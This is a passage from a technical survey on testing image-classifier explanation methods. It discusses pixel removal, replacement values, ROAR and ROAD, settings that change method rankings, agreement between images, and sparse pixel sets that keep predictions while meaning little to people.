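The left side is the information the altered image gives about the class, which limits the accuracy a new network can reach. The first term on the right is the information the altered image adds once the mask is known, and the test should measure this term. The second is the information the mask gives by itself. The third is the information the mask would add once the altered image is known.

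In the left-right task, the class carries one bit of information. If black paint makes the hole obvious, the equation becomes 1 = 0 + 1 − 0. The last term is zero because the image already shows the mask, so all of the mask's information is included in the result. If the fill completely hides where the object was, the equation becomes 0 = 0 + 1 − 1. The last term now cancels the mask's contribution, so the heatmap is scored correctly.

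To measure the leak, Rong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 masks alone, without pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% for a network that saw complete images. A second small network, which had to identify the replaced pixels, made almost no errors when the replacement was a fixed colour. The masks therefore contained a lot of class information and could be recovered from images altered in this way.

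### Filling the holes from their neighbours

Their remedy, noisy linear imputation, makes the replaced pixels harder to spot. It sets each missing pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

x(i, j) = ⅙ · (sum of the four direct neighbours) + 1⁄12 · (sum of the four diagonal neighbours).

The weights add up to one. If a neighbour is also missing, its value is another unknown, so the method solves the equations for all missing pixels together. It then adds a little random noise (standard deviation 0.1) so that a network can't recognise the replaced pixels by their exact averages.

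For example, take a vertical edge with brightness 0.9 on the left and 0.2 on the right. Two adjacent pixels are missing, u just left of the edge and v just right of it. Substituting the known neighbours' values gives u = v/6 + 0.633 and v = u/6 + 0.283, so u = 0.7 and v = 0.4. The fill turns the sharp edge into a ramp, which is far less conspicuous than two grey dots.

Rong and colleagues compared eight methods on CIFAR-10: Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop, each alone and in the SmoothGrad, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad versions. They ranked the methods using both removal orders, with and without retraining. The table gives the correlation between these rankings, where 1 means identical.

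| Rankings compared | Fixed colour | Noisy linear imputation |
|---|---|---|
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
| Most relevant first and least relevant first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With and without retraining, most relevant first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With and without retraining, least relevant first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

When removed pixels were filled with a fixed colour and the model was retrained, the SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients ranked worst of the four variants if the most relevant pixels were removed first, and best if the least relevant were removed first. With the new fill, it ranked best in both orders. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, which had performed best in the ROAR study, ranked third and fourth.

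Rong and colleagues dropped retraining because it now changed the rankings so little. They called the resulting test ROAD, for "remove and debias". Evaluating one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD and 3,903 seconds with ROAR on the same hardware.

Agreement between the two removal orders is only partly a sign of quality. One order tests necessity and the other tests sufficiency, so a correct test may rank methods differently under each. Rong and colleagues say that perfect agreement might not be desirable. But the near-zero correlations with a fixed fill colour are hard to explain by the difference between necessity and sufficiency alone, since changing only the fill raised them to about 0.6.

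*H-Sets* (2026) uses ROAD with only one removal order, on the grounds that both orders give the same results. A correlation of 0.6 doesn't justify that in general, although *Spectral-Spatial Interpretation* (2026) ran both orders on satellite images of burn scars and found that they ranked all nine methods identically. The same paper cautions that ROAD reduces some removal artefacts but does not eliminate every effect of unfamiliar images.

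### Compact masks and scattered masks

ROAD hides the mask better, but its score still depends on the mask's geometry. Song, Cha and Seo (2023) demonstrated the effect in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, using two selections that contain no information about any classifier. They replaced either scattered random pixels or one random rectangle of the same area in photographs of birds, and then retrained. With half of each image replaced, accuracy was 70.99% for the scattered pixels and 28.15% for the rectangle. With 90% replaced, it was 61.95% and 5.33%. Because ROAR treats lower accuracy after retraining as a sign of a better explanation, it would rate the random rectangle as excellent.

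Song and colleagues then blurred heatmaps from common methods. Blurring uses neither the image nor the classifier, so it cannot add information about what the classifier does, but it makes the marked areas more compact. In 81 comparisons on three datasets, Gaussian blur improved the ROAR score 76 times and the ROAD score 78 times. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already suggested that this effect might occur. In that paper, smoothing the proposed method's heatmaps raised their ROAR results on CIFAR-10 to about the level of Grad-CAM.

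In defense of the tests, smoothing may improve a noisy heatmap, just as averaging several readings from the same thermometer gives a better temperature estimate. Some of the 76 improvements may therefore reflect better heatmaps. This defense doesn't apply to the random rectangle, because it contains no information for smoothing to improve.

This bias is the opposite of the one Wang and Wang found without retraining, where scattered removal lowered the class score faster. The two results are compatible. Scattered holes disturb a network that was not trained on them, but a retrained network can infer the missing pixels from their neighbours, unless the hole is so large that the neighbours are missing too. ROAD's fill estimates the missing pixels from their neighbours before the network receives the image.

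In a retention test, ROAD's interpolation would probably favour scattered heatmaps. Suppose a heatmap keeps one pixel from every 4 × 4 block of a 256 × 256 photograph, or 4,096 pixels (6.25% of the image). Interpolation turns these into a blurred version of the whole scene, so distortion would be low even though the selection doesn't depend on the classifier. A compact heatmap of the same size would show one region sharply and a smooth smear elsewhere. A rate-distortion curve that uses ROAD's replacement values should therefore include a regular grid as a control, since part of any method's success could come from spreading its pixels out.

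*What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) comes close to such a curve by measuring sufficiency with ROAD's fill at fixed budgets of 10% and 20% of the pixels. *A Search Worth a Billion Pixels* uses the same fill to remove from about 0.0004% to 6.25% of the pixels in industrial inspection photographs, because the decisive evidence can be a tiny part of a very large image. This leaves the image almost intact, but it tests whether the removed pixels are necessary, not whether they are sufficient.

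### Training once on randomly masked images

Another approach is to adapt the classifier to missing pixels once, using masks chosen independently of any heatmap. All explanation methods are then tested on the same network, and the network cannot learn the classes from the shape of the masks.

Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024), in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, do this for single patches. They divide each image into 16 patches and continue training the classifier for 30 rounds, with one random patch set to zero in half of the images. For each test image, they delete each patch in turn, record how far the class score drops, and add up the heatmap's relevance within that patch. The in-domain single-deletion score is the rank correlation between the drops and the sums, averaged over the ImageNet validation images. For example, if four patches have drops of 4, 2, 1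 and 0 and relevance sums of 9, 5, 1 and 2, the rankings differ only in the order of the last two patches, and the correlation is 0.8.

The extra training changed the classifiers only slightly. The probability of the correct class changed by 0.049 on average, compared with a difference of 0.133 between ResNet-50 and VGG16. ResNet-50's accuracy on intact images rose from 76.12% to 76.92%. With the most damaging patch deleted from each image, it rose from 41.94% to 53.97%, so part of the original loss had occurred because the gap was unfamiliar.

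Hesse and colleagues compared 23 explanation methods. On ResNet-50, the best method that works with any network was Integrated Gradients with a uniform baseline, which scored only 0.25, while BagNet-33, a network designed to be easy to explain, reached 0.797. SmoothGrad made heatmaps worse, although it produced the best Integrated Gradients variant in the ROAD study. Without the extra training, Grad-CAM methods ranked above Integrated Gradients, but the overall rankings with and without that training had a correlation of 0.89, so unfamiliar images affected the top places most.

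The score depends little on the replacement values. The ranking with zeros had a correlation of 0.99 with the ranking with random values and 0.96 with the ranking with blur. This stability probably comes from an easier test, in which 15 of the 16 patches always stay in place. The test corresponds to a single point on a rate-distortion curve, where about 94% of the image is kept. Like other deletion tests, the score also understates the importance of duplicate evidence, such as either dog in a picture of two.

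Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, allow larger masks. They continue training the classifier on images from which they have removed up to a share β of the pixels at random. When they test a heatmap, they never remove more than that share. For an image with n pixels and an explanation of s pixels, the sufficiency test removes

min( α(n − s), βn )

randomly chosen pixels from outside the explanation, where α is the share the tester would like to remove. The score is the resulting loss of accuracy, so lower is better. A matching test removes pixels from inside the explanation.

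To check the test, they started from a SmoothGrad-Squared or Grad-CAM heatmap and replaced 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of it with noise. Versions with less noise should always rank higher. They compared F-Fidelity with plain removal, ROAR and R-Fidelity, which removes pixels at random in the same way but skips the extra training. The table shows how well each test recovered the correct order when it removed the most relevant pixels. A score of −1 is perfect, and 1 means the order is exactly reversed.

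| Dataset and heatmap | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny-ImageNet, Grad-CAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR almost exactly reversed the order for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, so the noisier heatmap nearly always scored better. Zheng and colleagues suspect that the mask leaked information and that training runs did not converge properly. In three of the four cases, R-Fidelity did as well as F-Fidelity, which suggests that removing fewer pixels helped more than the extra training. The comparison did not include ROAD.

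When the tests kept the most relevant pixels instead, all four recovered the correct order every time (correlation 1.00), including plain removal, which does not correct for unfamiliar images. This is the most encouraging result for ordinary rate-distortion curves, which also keep the top-ranked pixels. But distinguishing a heatmap from a noisier copy of itself is easy, so the result does not show that the tests can fairly compare Grad-CAM's compact regions with the scattered pixels of a gradient heatmap.

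F-Fidelity's limit on removal also prevents it from testing low rates. If an image has 1,000 pixels, the explanation has 50, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the sufficiency test removes only 100 of the 950 other pixels. The classifier still receives 900 pixels, 850 of which are not part of the explanation. A good score therefore shows only that removing some of the other pixels has little effect on the classifier's output, not that the 50 are enough on their own.

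### Reactions to half-revealed images

*DECAF* (You, 2026) measures more directly how much a classifier reacts to incomplete images. It starts from an uninformative image and gradually reveals two versions of a photograph that show the same object against different backgrounds. If the complete versions give almost the same output, the background hardly matters to the prediction, and any difference between the outputs along the way counts as "fragility". In an audit of 72 models, changing only how the images were revealed increased the total response by nearly 80%. Fragility more than quadrupled, while the part of the response that agreed with the final difference barely changed.

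Fragility can have causes other than unfamiliar images, such as closeness to a decision boundary. Still, the result suggests that rate-distortion curves with different replacement values may differ mostly in classifier reactions that disappear once the image is complete. *DECAF* also uses the in-domain single-deletion score to compare its own explanations with others on ImageNet, but this does not test whether the score is right.

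### Extending the correction to low rates

A tester could apply the same idea to the point on a rate-distortion curve where 5% of the pixels are kept. They would train the classifier once on images that keep random sets of pixels of every size, with the other pixels replaced by the same values as in the test, and then compute every method's distortion on that classifier. The original and altered outputs would come from the same classifier, so the distortion would still be zero when every pixel is kept.

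The training masks would have to include compact regions as well as scattered pixels, or one type of heatmap would produce more familiar images than the other. The heatmaps would also have to explain the adapted network, and heavy masking may change that network far more than the single patches used by Hesse and colleagues did. For example, a network that often has to classify photographs with the dog hidden is likely to start using the grass, even if the original network ignored it.

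## How test settings change the ranking of methods

Before scoring any method, the tester has to choose the replacement values, the size of the pieces to remove and the order of removal. These choices can change which method ranks first, even if the classifier and the heatmaps stay the same.

Suppose a classifier computes 0.6a + 0.4b and the image has a = 0.5 and b = 1, which gives a score of 0.7. If the value that isn't kept is replaced with zero, keeping only b gives a score of 0.4 and a distortion of 0.3² = 0.09, while keeping only a gives a score of 0.3 and a distortion of 0.16. If it is replaced with one instead, keeping only a gives a distortion of 0 because b was already 1, while keeping only b raises the score to 1 and gives a distortion of 0.09.

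| Replacement | Distortion, keep a | Distortion, keep b | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 0.16 | 0.09 | b |
| Ones | 0 | 0.09 | a |
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0 | b |
| Any value from 0 to 1, equally likely | 0.053 | 0.03 | b |
| 0 or 1, equally likely | 0.08 | 0.09 | a |

Gradient sensitivity ranks a first because a has the larger weight. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline multiplies each weight by the input's value, which gives 0.3 for a and 0.4 for b, so it ranks b first. Integrated Gradients therefore scores better than gradient sensitivity when the test fills in zeros, and worse when it fills in ones. Both heatmaps describe the classifier correctly, but filling in zeros uses the same reference point as Integrated Gradients.

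The last three replacements all average 0.5 but still give different rankings. Random values add variance to the output, and replacing a adds more than replacing b because a has a larger weight. With coin flips, the extra variance outweighs the advantage of keeping b.

### Forty versions of one test

Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how much such choices matter for photographs. They ran pixel flipping on 100 ImageNet images in 40 versions. These combined four numbers of patches per image (25, 100, 500 and 5,000), two ResNet50 networks with different training, and five replacements:

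- the average colour of the dataset
- content from a random training image
- a colour drawn from the image itself
- a simple inpainting algorithm that works from the surrounding pixels
- a diffusion model that generates plausible content.

Across the 40 versions, removing the most relevant patches first gave 17 different rankings of six explanation methods and a random order, and removing the least relevant first gave 23. The table compares three of the methods under two of the replacements.

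| Replacement | Removed first | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random training image | Most relevant | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradient sensitivity |
| Random training image | Least relevant | LRP | Gradient sensitivity | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Most relevant | LRP | Gradient sensitivity | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion model | Least relevant | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradient sensitivity |

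Integrated Gradients is best in two rows and worst in the other two, so it could rank first or last in a paper that used only one of these versions.

To compare the replacements themselves, Blücher and colleagues remove patches in random order and record the probability of the class that the classifier originally predicted. The average of this probability over the curve is the R-OMS ("reference-out-of-model-scope") score. A score near 1 means the classifier still recognises the original class in heavily altered images, while a score near 0 means the probability collapses after a few random patches are replaced. Blücher and colleagues track the original class because a classifier can be very confident about an altered image for the wrong reason, for example if it classifies the replaced patches as a checkerboard.

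The choice of replacement affected this score most, with a typical spread of 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the classifier and 0.037 for the patches' shape. The diffusion model gave the highest scores. Content pasted from random training images scored poorly, which Blücher and colleagues attribute to its contradicting the rest of the image. Training also mattered, as only one of the two ResNet50 networks stayed confident when flat colour covered much of the image.

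With the lowest-scoring replacements, the random order beat established explanation methods in both removal orders. A tester can check for this with little computation, because the random curve requires no heatmaps.

### Why the two removal orders disagree

One reason for the disagreement is that one order tests necessity and the other tests sufficiency. Blücher and colleagues found another reason, which depends only on the replacement. The R-OMS score, R, is also the area under the random-order curve. Since a probability lies between 0 and 1, removing the most relevant patches first can lower this area by at most R, and removing the least relevant first can raise it by at most 1 − R.

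With a harsh replacement and R = 0.2, all methods that beat the random order lie within a range of 0.2 in one test and 0.8 in the other. In the narrower range, small differences decide the ranking. Consistent with this, the gaps between methods in the experiments grew with R when the most relevant patches were replaced first (a correlation of 0.88) and shrank with R when the least relevant were replaced first (−0.92).

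Sparse explanations keep the top-ranked pixels, so comparing them corresponds to removing the least relevant pixels first. In this test, the replacements that the classifier handles best leave the least room to distinguish the methods. That limit applies to the area under the whole curve, and there is probably more room when few pixels are kept. With only 5% of the image left, for example, even a good inpainter may fail to restore the object.

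Blücher and colleagues propose adding the two gains over the random order. If A₁ is the area with the most relevant patches removed first and A₂ the area with the least relevant removed first, the sum is

(R − A₁) + (A₂ − R) = A₂ − A₁.

The symmetric relevance gain reduces to A₂ − A₁ because R cancels out, so a replacement that raises or lowers all the curves by the same amount doesn't change it. If the areas R, A₁ and A₂ are 0.3, 0.15 and 0.55, the gain is 0.40. It is still 0.40 if a milder replacement adds 0.2 to all three.

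The combined score reduced the number of different rankings across the 40 versions to seven, and the remaining disagreements involved neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across the versions was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the separate gains.

A consistent score can still be wrong for a given purpose. If the score adds the gains for necessity and sufficiency, a method with gains of 0.20 and 0.10 totals 0.30 and beats a method with gains of 0.05 and 0.20, which totals 0.25. The second method is still the better choice for finding a few pixels that preserve the output, because its sufficiency gain is higher.

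The combined score still gives some advantage to explanations calculated with the same replacement as the test. With 25 patches and simple inpainting, Shapley values scored 0.47 when calculated with the same inpainting and 0.40 when calculated with the average colour. LRP scored 0.35, gradient sensitivity 0.25 and Integrated Gradients 0.23. Averaging over noisy copies raised gradient sensitivity to 0.30 but lowered Integrated Gradients to 0.12, although it had produced the best variant of Integrated Gradients with ROAD's interpolation.

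### Choosing settings to favour a method

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström (2024), in *From Flexibility to Manipulation*, asked how much someone could gain by choosing the settings deliberately. They compared LRP, gradient sensitivity and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP, by removing the most relevant pixels first and calculating the area under the curve, where lower is better. They allowed only settings that are common in the literature:

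- three step sizes, for example 14, 28 or 56 pixels at a time on small images
- three replacements: Gaussian noise, uniform noise or blur
- relevance scores with or without normalisation.

On MNIST, changing only the replacement for removed pixels from uniform noise to blur moved LRP from last to first. With noise, LRP scored 25.19, gradient sensitivity 20.23 and KernelSHAP 23.94 (lower is better). With blur, LRP scored 19.31, gradient sensitivity 22.96 and KernelSHAP 24.87.

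They then searched for the combination of settings that most favoured each method over the other two. On PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of small chest X-rays, each method ranked first under some combination.

| Settings chosen to favour | LRP | Gradient sensitivity | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard settings) | 21.31 | 23.28 | 22.06 |
| LRP | 43.53 | 47.42 | 45.30 |
| Gradient sensitivity | 25.86 | 19.61 | 19.99 |
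| KernelSHAP | 26.42 | 19.95 | 19.55 |

Only scores in the same row are comparable. The areas seem to be sums over the steps, so removing fewer pixels at a time gives more steps and a larger total. The differences between gradient sensitivity and KernelSHAP in the last two rows are small enough that they could be due to chance, but LRP's fall from first to last is much clearer.

The ranking on ImageNet was harder to manipulate. Gradient sensitivity stayed first in all three searches, though its lead over KernelSHAP fell from 2.9% to 0.6% with the settings chosen for KernelSHAP. The search may have missed some reversals because it maximises differences in raw scores rather than in rank, and raw scores depend on the number of steps.

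To guard against settings chosen to favour one method, Wickstrøm and colleagues propose the mean resilience rank, which ranks the methods under every allowed combination of settings and averages the results. With three methods, first place counts as 0, second as 0.33 and third as 0.67. On ImageNet, LRP averaged 0.26, so it must have come first under at least one combination, although the search for settings favourable to LRP had not found such a combination.

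With the defence, the average distortion over all four datasets was 0.29 for LRP, 0.31 for KernelSHAP and 0.41 for gradient sensitivity. Gradient sensitivity had ranked first on three of the four datasets with the standard settings, so the defence reversed the conclusion most readers would have drawn.

The defence requires running every method under every combination, which takes a lot of computation when the list is long. The choice of list can also favour some methods. For example, adding several kinds of blur helps methods that do well with blur. Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge that a badly chosen list can make manipulation easier. A tester could reduce this risk by publishing the list before running the methods.

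### Do the images agree with one another?

Even with fixed settings, a ranking based on averages may not hold for single images. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, tested this on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. They treated each image as a judge that ranks the explanation methods, and measured how well the judges agreed with Krippendorff's alpha,

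α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

α is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings are random. For two methods and many images, α equals (2p − 1)², where p is the share of images on which the better method wins. Researchers often consider judges unreliable when α is below 0.65, which corresponds to the better method winning on about 90% of the images.

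Tomsett and colleagues compared gradient sensitivity, gradient × input, Deep Taylor decomposition and SHAP. They replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, one at a time, with either the average colour or random colours. The table gives α for these four methods.

| Removed first | Pixels replaced | Average colour | Random colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relevant | 20 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Most relevant | 100 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
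| Least relevant | 20 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Least relevant | 100 | 0.23 | 0.28 |

The highest α in the study was 0.48, for a set of methods that included an edge detector, which ranked low on most images. With two methods, an α of 0.37 would mean that the better one wins on about 80% of images, and an α of 0.13 would mean that it wins on about 68%.

The average scores had very narrow confidence intervals because there were so many images. A study can therefore show with near certainty that one method is better on average, yet not reliably show which explanation to trust for a particular image. This matters more to a doctor interpreting one scan than to someone choosing a default method for a software library.

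Even a perfect test would have a low α if one method truly explained some images better and another method explained others better, so low agreement doesn't necessarily mean the test is flawed. The effect of the replacement colours is harder to justify. For the same heatmaps and images, the correlation between scores from replacing pixels with average colours and scores from replacing them with random colours was only 0.57 to 0.77, depending on the method.

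The two removal orders also produced opposite average rankings. The edge detector and Deep Taylor decomposition did best when the least relevant pixels were removed first. Tomsett and colleagues explain that such heatmaps give low relevance to large areas of uniform colour, and painting these over with the average colour removes little information. Gradient × input and SHAP did worse than a random order in this test. Both assign negative relevance to pixels they score as evidence against the class, so the test removes those pixels first. The classifier was already over 99% confident on 59% of the images, which left little room for its confidence to rise. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or lower, both methods beat the random order.

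Later work has tried to make the rankings more consistent across images. *Enhancing Post-Hoc Explanation Benchmark Reliability for Image Classification* (2023) changes how the classifier is trained, so its rankings apply to classifiers trained that way. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) adapts two of the consistency checks and stresses that consistency is necessary but not sufficient for a valid score.

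### What pixel flipping captures

Maeß and colleagues asked which properties of a heatmap lead to a good pixel-flipping score. They made a table with one row per pixel and one column per class, where each column is the heatmap for that class, scaled so that its entries add up to 1. The table's singular values, σ₁, σ₂ and so on from largest to smallest, measure how strongly it can amplify different combinations of class scores.

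Stability and sensitivity are both calculated from this list. Stability is 1/σ₁, which is low if large positive and negative relevance scores cancel out, as they do in noisy heatmaps. Sensitivity is the square root of the sum of the squared σ's. If every class has the same heatmap, only σ₁ is above zero. The combined measure is stability times sensitivity. Three made-up examples with two pixels and two classes show how it works.

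| Heatmap for class 1 | Heatmap for class 2 | Stability | Sensitivity | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (3, −2) | (−2, 3) | 0.2 | 5.10 | 1.02 |

The clean heatmaps that distinguish the classes score best. The identical heatmaps lack sensitivity, and the noisy ones lack stability.

LRP's smoothing parameter, γ, gives extra weight to positive contributions. Raising it made the heatmaps more stable but less specific to the class. On ImageNet, the best γ was 0.3 according to pixel flipping and 0.04 according to the combined measure. Maeß and colleagues use 0.3 as their example of a heatmap that is free of noise but may fail to separate the classes. Pixel flipping could easily miss this fault, because it tracks the score of one class and never compares the heatmaps of different classes.

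The best noise level for SmoothGrad also depended on the measure. It was 0.32 for the combined measure, 0.1 for pixel flipping, and 0.03 for entropy, which is low when a heatmap concentrates its relevance on few pixels. On MNIST, the rankings from pixel flipping and the combined measure were more similar. LRP and Shapley values were at the top of both, followed by Integrated Gradients and then SmoothGrad.

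The results show that a method's rank can depend on which score its developers used to tune it. These disagreements do not show that pixel flipping is wrong, because the combined measure never runs the classifier on an altered image. Swapping the two heatmaps in the first row of the table would give each class the other's explanation, a mistake that pixel flipping would detect, but the product would stay at 1.41.

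### The dispute over inpainting

Heiß, Levie and colleagues (2020), in *In-Distribution Interpretability for Challenging Modalities*, use inpainting to avoid off-distribution inputs. They train a second network to fill the gaps and a critic network to distinguish the results from real data. For photographs, they credit this approach to earlier work by Chang and others. Their own experiments use recordings of musical instruments and maps of radio signals.

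The CartoonX paper rejects inpainting for photographs. Kolek and colleagues give the example of an inpainter that always draws a car when a traffic light is visible. If a mask omits the car, a reader can't tell whether the car was unimportant to the classifier or the inpainter put it back. The ShearletX paper avoids inpainting for the same reason.

Filling in the hidden pixels by inpainting can skew a comparison when explanations keep only a small part of the image. Suppose a classifier recognises cars only by the car itself, and 90% of photographs with a traffic light also contain a car. In a photograph with both, the traffic light covers 1% of the image and the car 20%. One explanation keeps only the traffic light. An inpainter that has learned the pattern draws a car nine times out of ten, so if the class probability is 1 with a car and 0 without one, the distortion is 0.1. If the hidden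 pixels are filled with noise instead, no car appears and the distortion is 1. Inpainting therefore makes the traffic light look like an excellent sparse explanation, although the classifier ignores traffic lights.

Heiß and colleagues could reply that this distortion measures something reasonable, namely how the classifier's output varies among realistic images that share the retained part. A traffic light makes a car likely, so it helps predict the output. However, the distortion then depends on patterns in photographs as well as on the classifier. Using noise separates the two better, but the classifier's response to noise may have little to do with how it treats real images.

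The radio maps show how the replacement can change what the test measures. A network estimates signal strength across a city from building locations and a few measurements. If the test leaves out the unselected measurements, it identifies the measurements that make the estimated signal stronger. If the test fills them in from a second network, which overestimates the signal when buildings are missing, it identifies the measurements and buildings that make the estimated signal weaker. Heiß and colleagues present both results as answers to different questions.

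The two sides overlap, since Ron Levie, Joan Bruna and Gitta Kutyniok co-wrote both the 2020 paper and the CartoonX paper. In their companion chapter on RDE, Kolek and colleagues list constants, noise and blur as off-distribution and inpainting as the only common strategy that keeps images realistic. The CartoonX paper acknowledges that its noise, which matches the image at each scale, does not represent the data accurately, and names inpainting as a subject for future work.

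Experiments by Blücher and colleagues offer some support for inpainting. Vision transformers can leave out image patches entirely, so they need no replacement. With patches left out, the class probabilities and the network's internal activity closely matched those obtained when a diffusion model filled the gaps. If the diffusion model had restored a lot of missing evidence, inpainting should have given clearly higher probabilities than leaving the patches out. But the experiments removed random patches, which usually leaves parts of the object visible, so they are weaker evidence about masks that an optimiser has adjusted to make the inpainter restore as much as possible.

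The R-OMS score can't settle the dispute, because it rises both when the classifier handles the altered images well and when the inpainter redraws the evidence.

The objection to inpainting is strongest when optimising a mask and weaker when testing finished heatmaps, because these could not adapt to the inpainter. Even then, inpainting probably favours scattered pixels, as ROAD's interpolation does. It is sensible to test with both noise and inpainting. If a method wins with both, its success isn't explained by the objection to noise or the objection to inpainting. If it wins only with inpainting, the tester should check the filled images to see whether the inpainter has restored the missing object.

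### What to report

Tomsett and colleagues recommend using several scores, analysing variants of each one and investigating why results vary. For a comparison of output distortion at a given sparsity, the evidence above suggests that a report should state:

- **The classifier and its output.** This includes how it was trained, since two networks with the same architecture can react differently to the same replacement, and whether distortion refers to scores or probabilities.
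- **The units.** The report should say whether the test keeps pixels, patches or transform coefficients, how many there are, and how it combines pixel scores within a patch.
- **The ordering.** Negative relevance scores and ties need an explicit rule.
- **The replacement.** Readers need the exact values or distribution, the number of random draws, and whether the replacement depends on the pixels kept. At least one other type of replacement should be included.
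- **The rates.** Distortion at named rates is more useful than an area alone, because curves can cross.
- **A random order.** Its distortion at the same rates, with the same replacement, shows how much room there was for improvement.
- **Variation between images.** The share of images on which the best method beats the runner-up is easy to understand.
- **The choice of settings.** The report should list every combination tried, including those that gave a different winner, and name the score used to tune each method.

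A result in this form, with invented numbers, could read: "With 5% of the pixels kept, method A has a mean squared distortion of 0.08 with noise and 0.05 with inpainting, compared with 0.12 and 0.06 for method B and 0.40 and 0.15 for a random order. A beats B on 71% of 1,000 images with noise and on 54% with inpainting." A reader could see from this that A's advantage depends largely on the noise.

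## Small pixel sets that keep the prediction but mean little to people

An explanation can have very low distortion and still mean nothing to the person reading it, even when the test settings are well chosen. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) found in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* that classifiers stayed accurate and confident on images with 95% of the pixels masked, although people could rarely name the object from the remaining pixels.

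### Searching backwards for a sufficient set

The study looks for sufficient input subsets, which Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) introduced in *What made you do this?* A set S of pixels is sufficient if

*f*(x_S) ≥ τ,

where x_S is the image with every pixel outside S masked, *f* is the probability of the predicted class, and τ is a chosen threshold. No smaller set inside S should reach the threshold. If the original probability is also at least τ = 0.99, the two probabilities differ by at most 0.01, so the squared distortion is at most 0.0001.

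The search is called backward selection:

1. Start with the complete image.
2. Mask each remaining pixel on its own, run the classifier, and put the pixel back.
3. Permanently remove the pixel whose masking left the class probability highest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no pixels are left.
5. Restore the pixels in reverse order, starting with the last one removed, until the probability reaches the threshold.

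Backward selection helps when pixels matter only in combination. Take the earlier score 0.6·x₁x₂ + 0.4·x₃, with all inputs equal to 1, zeros as the mask and a threshold of 0.6. Backward selection removes x₃ first and returns x₁ and x₂. A forward search starts with x₃, the best single input, and then needs all three to reach the threshold. Backward selection does not always find the smallest set, but no single pixel can be dropped from its result without the score falling below the threshold.

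A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so the search takes about half a million classifier runs. An ImageNet image of 299 × 299 pixels would need about 4 billion. For ImageNet, Carter, Jain and colleagues therefore use the gradient to estimate how masking each pixel would change the probability, and remove 100 pixels at a time, which takes about 900 gradient calculations. The resulting sets must still reach the threshold but may be larger than those from the full search.

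### How few pixels were enough

On CIFAR-10 images that the classifiers recognised with at least 99% confidence, the average sufficient set covered 2.2% to 2.5% of the image, or 22 to 26 pixels. On ImageNet, Inception v3 needed 9.1% of the image on average to reach 90% confidence. Class averages ranged from 1.1% for bearskin hats to 40% for English foxhounds.

Carter and colleagues then kept only the pixels that backward selection removed last, 5% of each image on CIFAR-10 and 10% on ImageNet. They tested the original classifiers on these images and also trained new classifiers on them. The table gives accuracy in percent.

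| Classifier | Complete images | Selected pixels | Random pixels | Retrained, selected pixels | Retrained, random pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | 92.52 | 92.48 | 9.98 | 92.49 | 50.25 |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 95.17 | 94.76 | 10.08 | 94.96 | 51.27 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 93.69 | 93.27 | 10.02 | 92.60 | 53.66 |
| Inception v3, ImageNet | 77.21 | 73.87 | 0.75 | 71.37 | 64.53 |
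| ResNet50, ImageNet | 76.13 | 45.14 | 0.28 | 65.71 | 55.70 |

Four people also tried to classify 100 CIFAR-10 images that the networks had recognised correctly with at least 99% confidence. With 5% of the pixels they were right 19.2% of the time, with 30% of the pixels 40.0%, and with half of them 68.2%. Guessing would give 10%, and people get about 94% right on complete images. The gap between 19.2% and the networks' accuracy is so large that the small number of participants matters little.

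For ImageNet, the paper has no such experiment and relies on examples. In a photograph of a pizza, the sufficient set lay mainly on the shape of the plate and the table. For a traffic light, it consisted of pixels in the sky.

### What a low distortion leaves open

The paper does not report squared distortion, but its CIFAR-10 figures are enough to calculate it. With 5% of the pixels kept, ResNet18's probability for the predicted class rose by 0.016 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.094. The mean squared distortion is therefore 0.016² + 0.094², or about 0.009. It is 0.013 for ResNet20 and 0.006 for VGG16.

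These scores are almost perfect at a very low rate, but they come from pixels in which people mostly can't see the object. A heatmap that marks a dog's head could easily score worse if the classifier's confidence drops when only the head is shown. A ranking by distortion would then put the unreadable explanation first. That order is right for someone who wants to reproduce the output from few pixels, but not for someone who wants to understand the decision. Finding out whether an explanation helps people requires a separate test.

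### A defect in the model or an artefact of the search?

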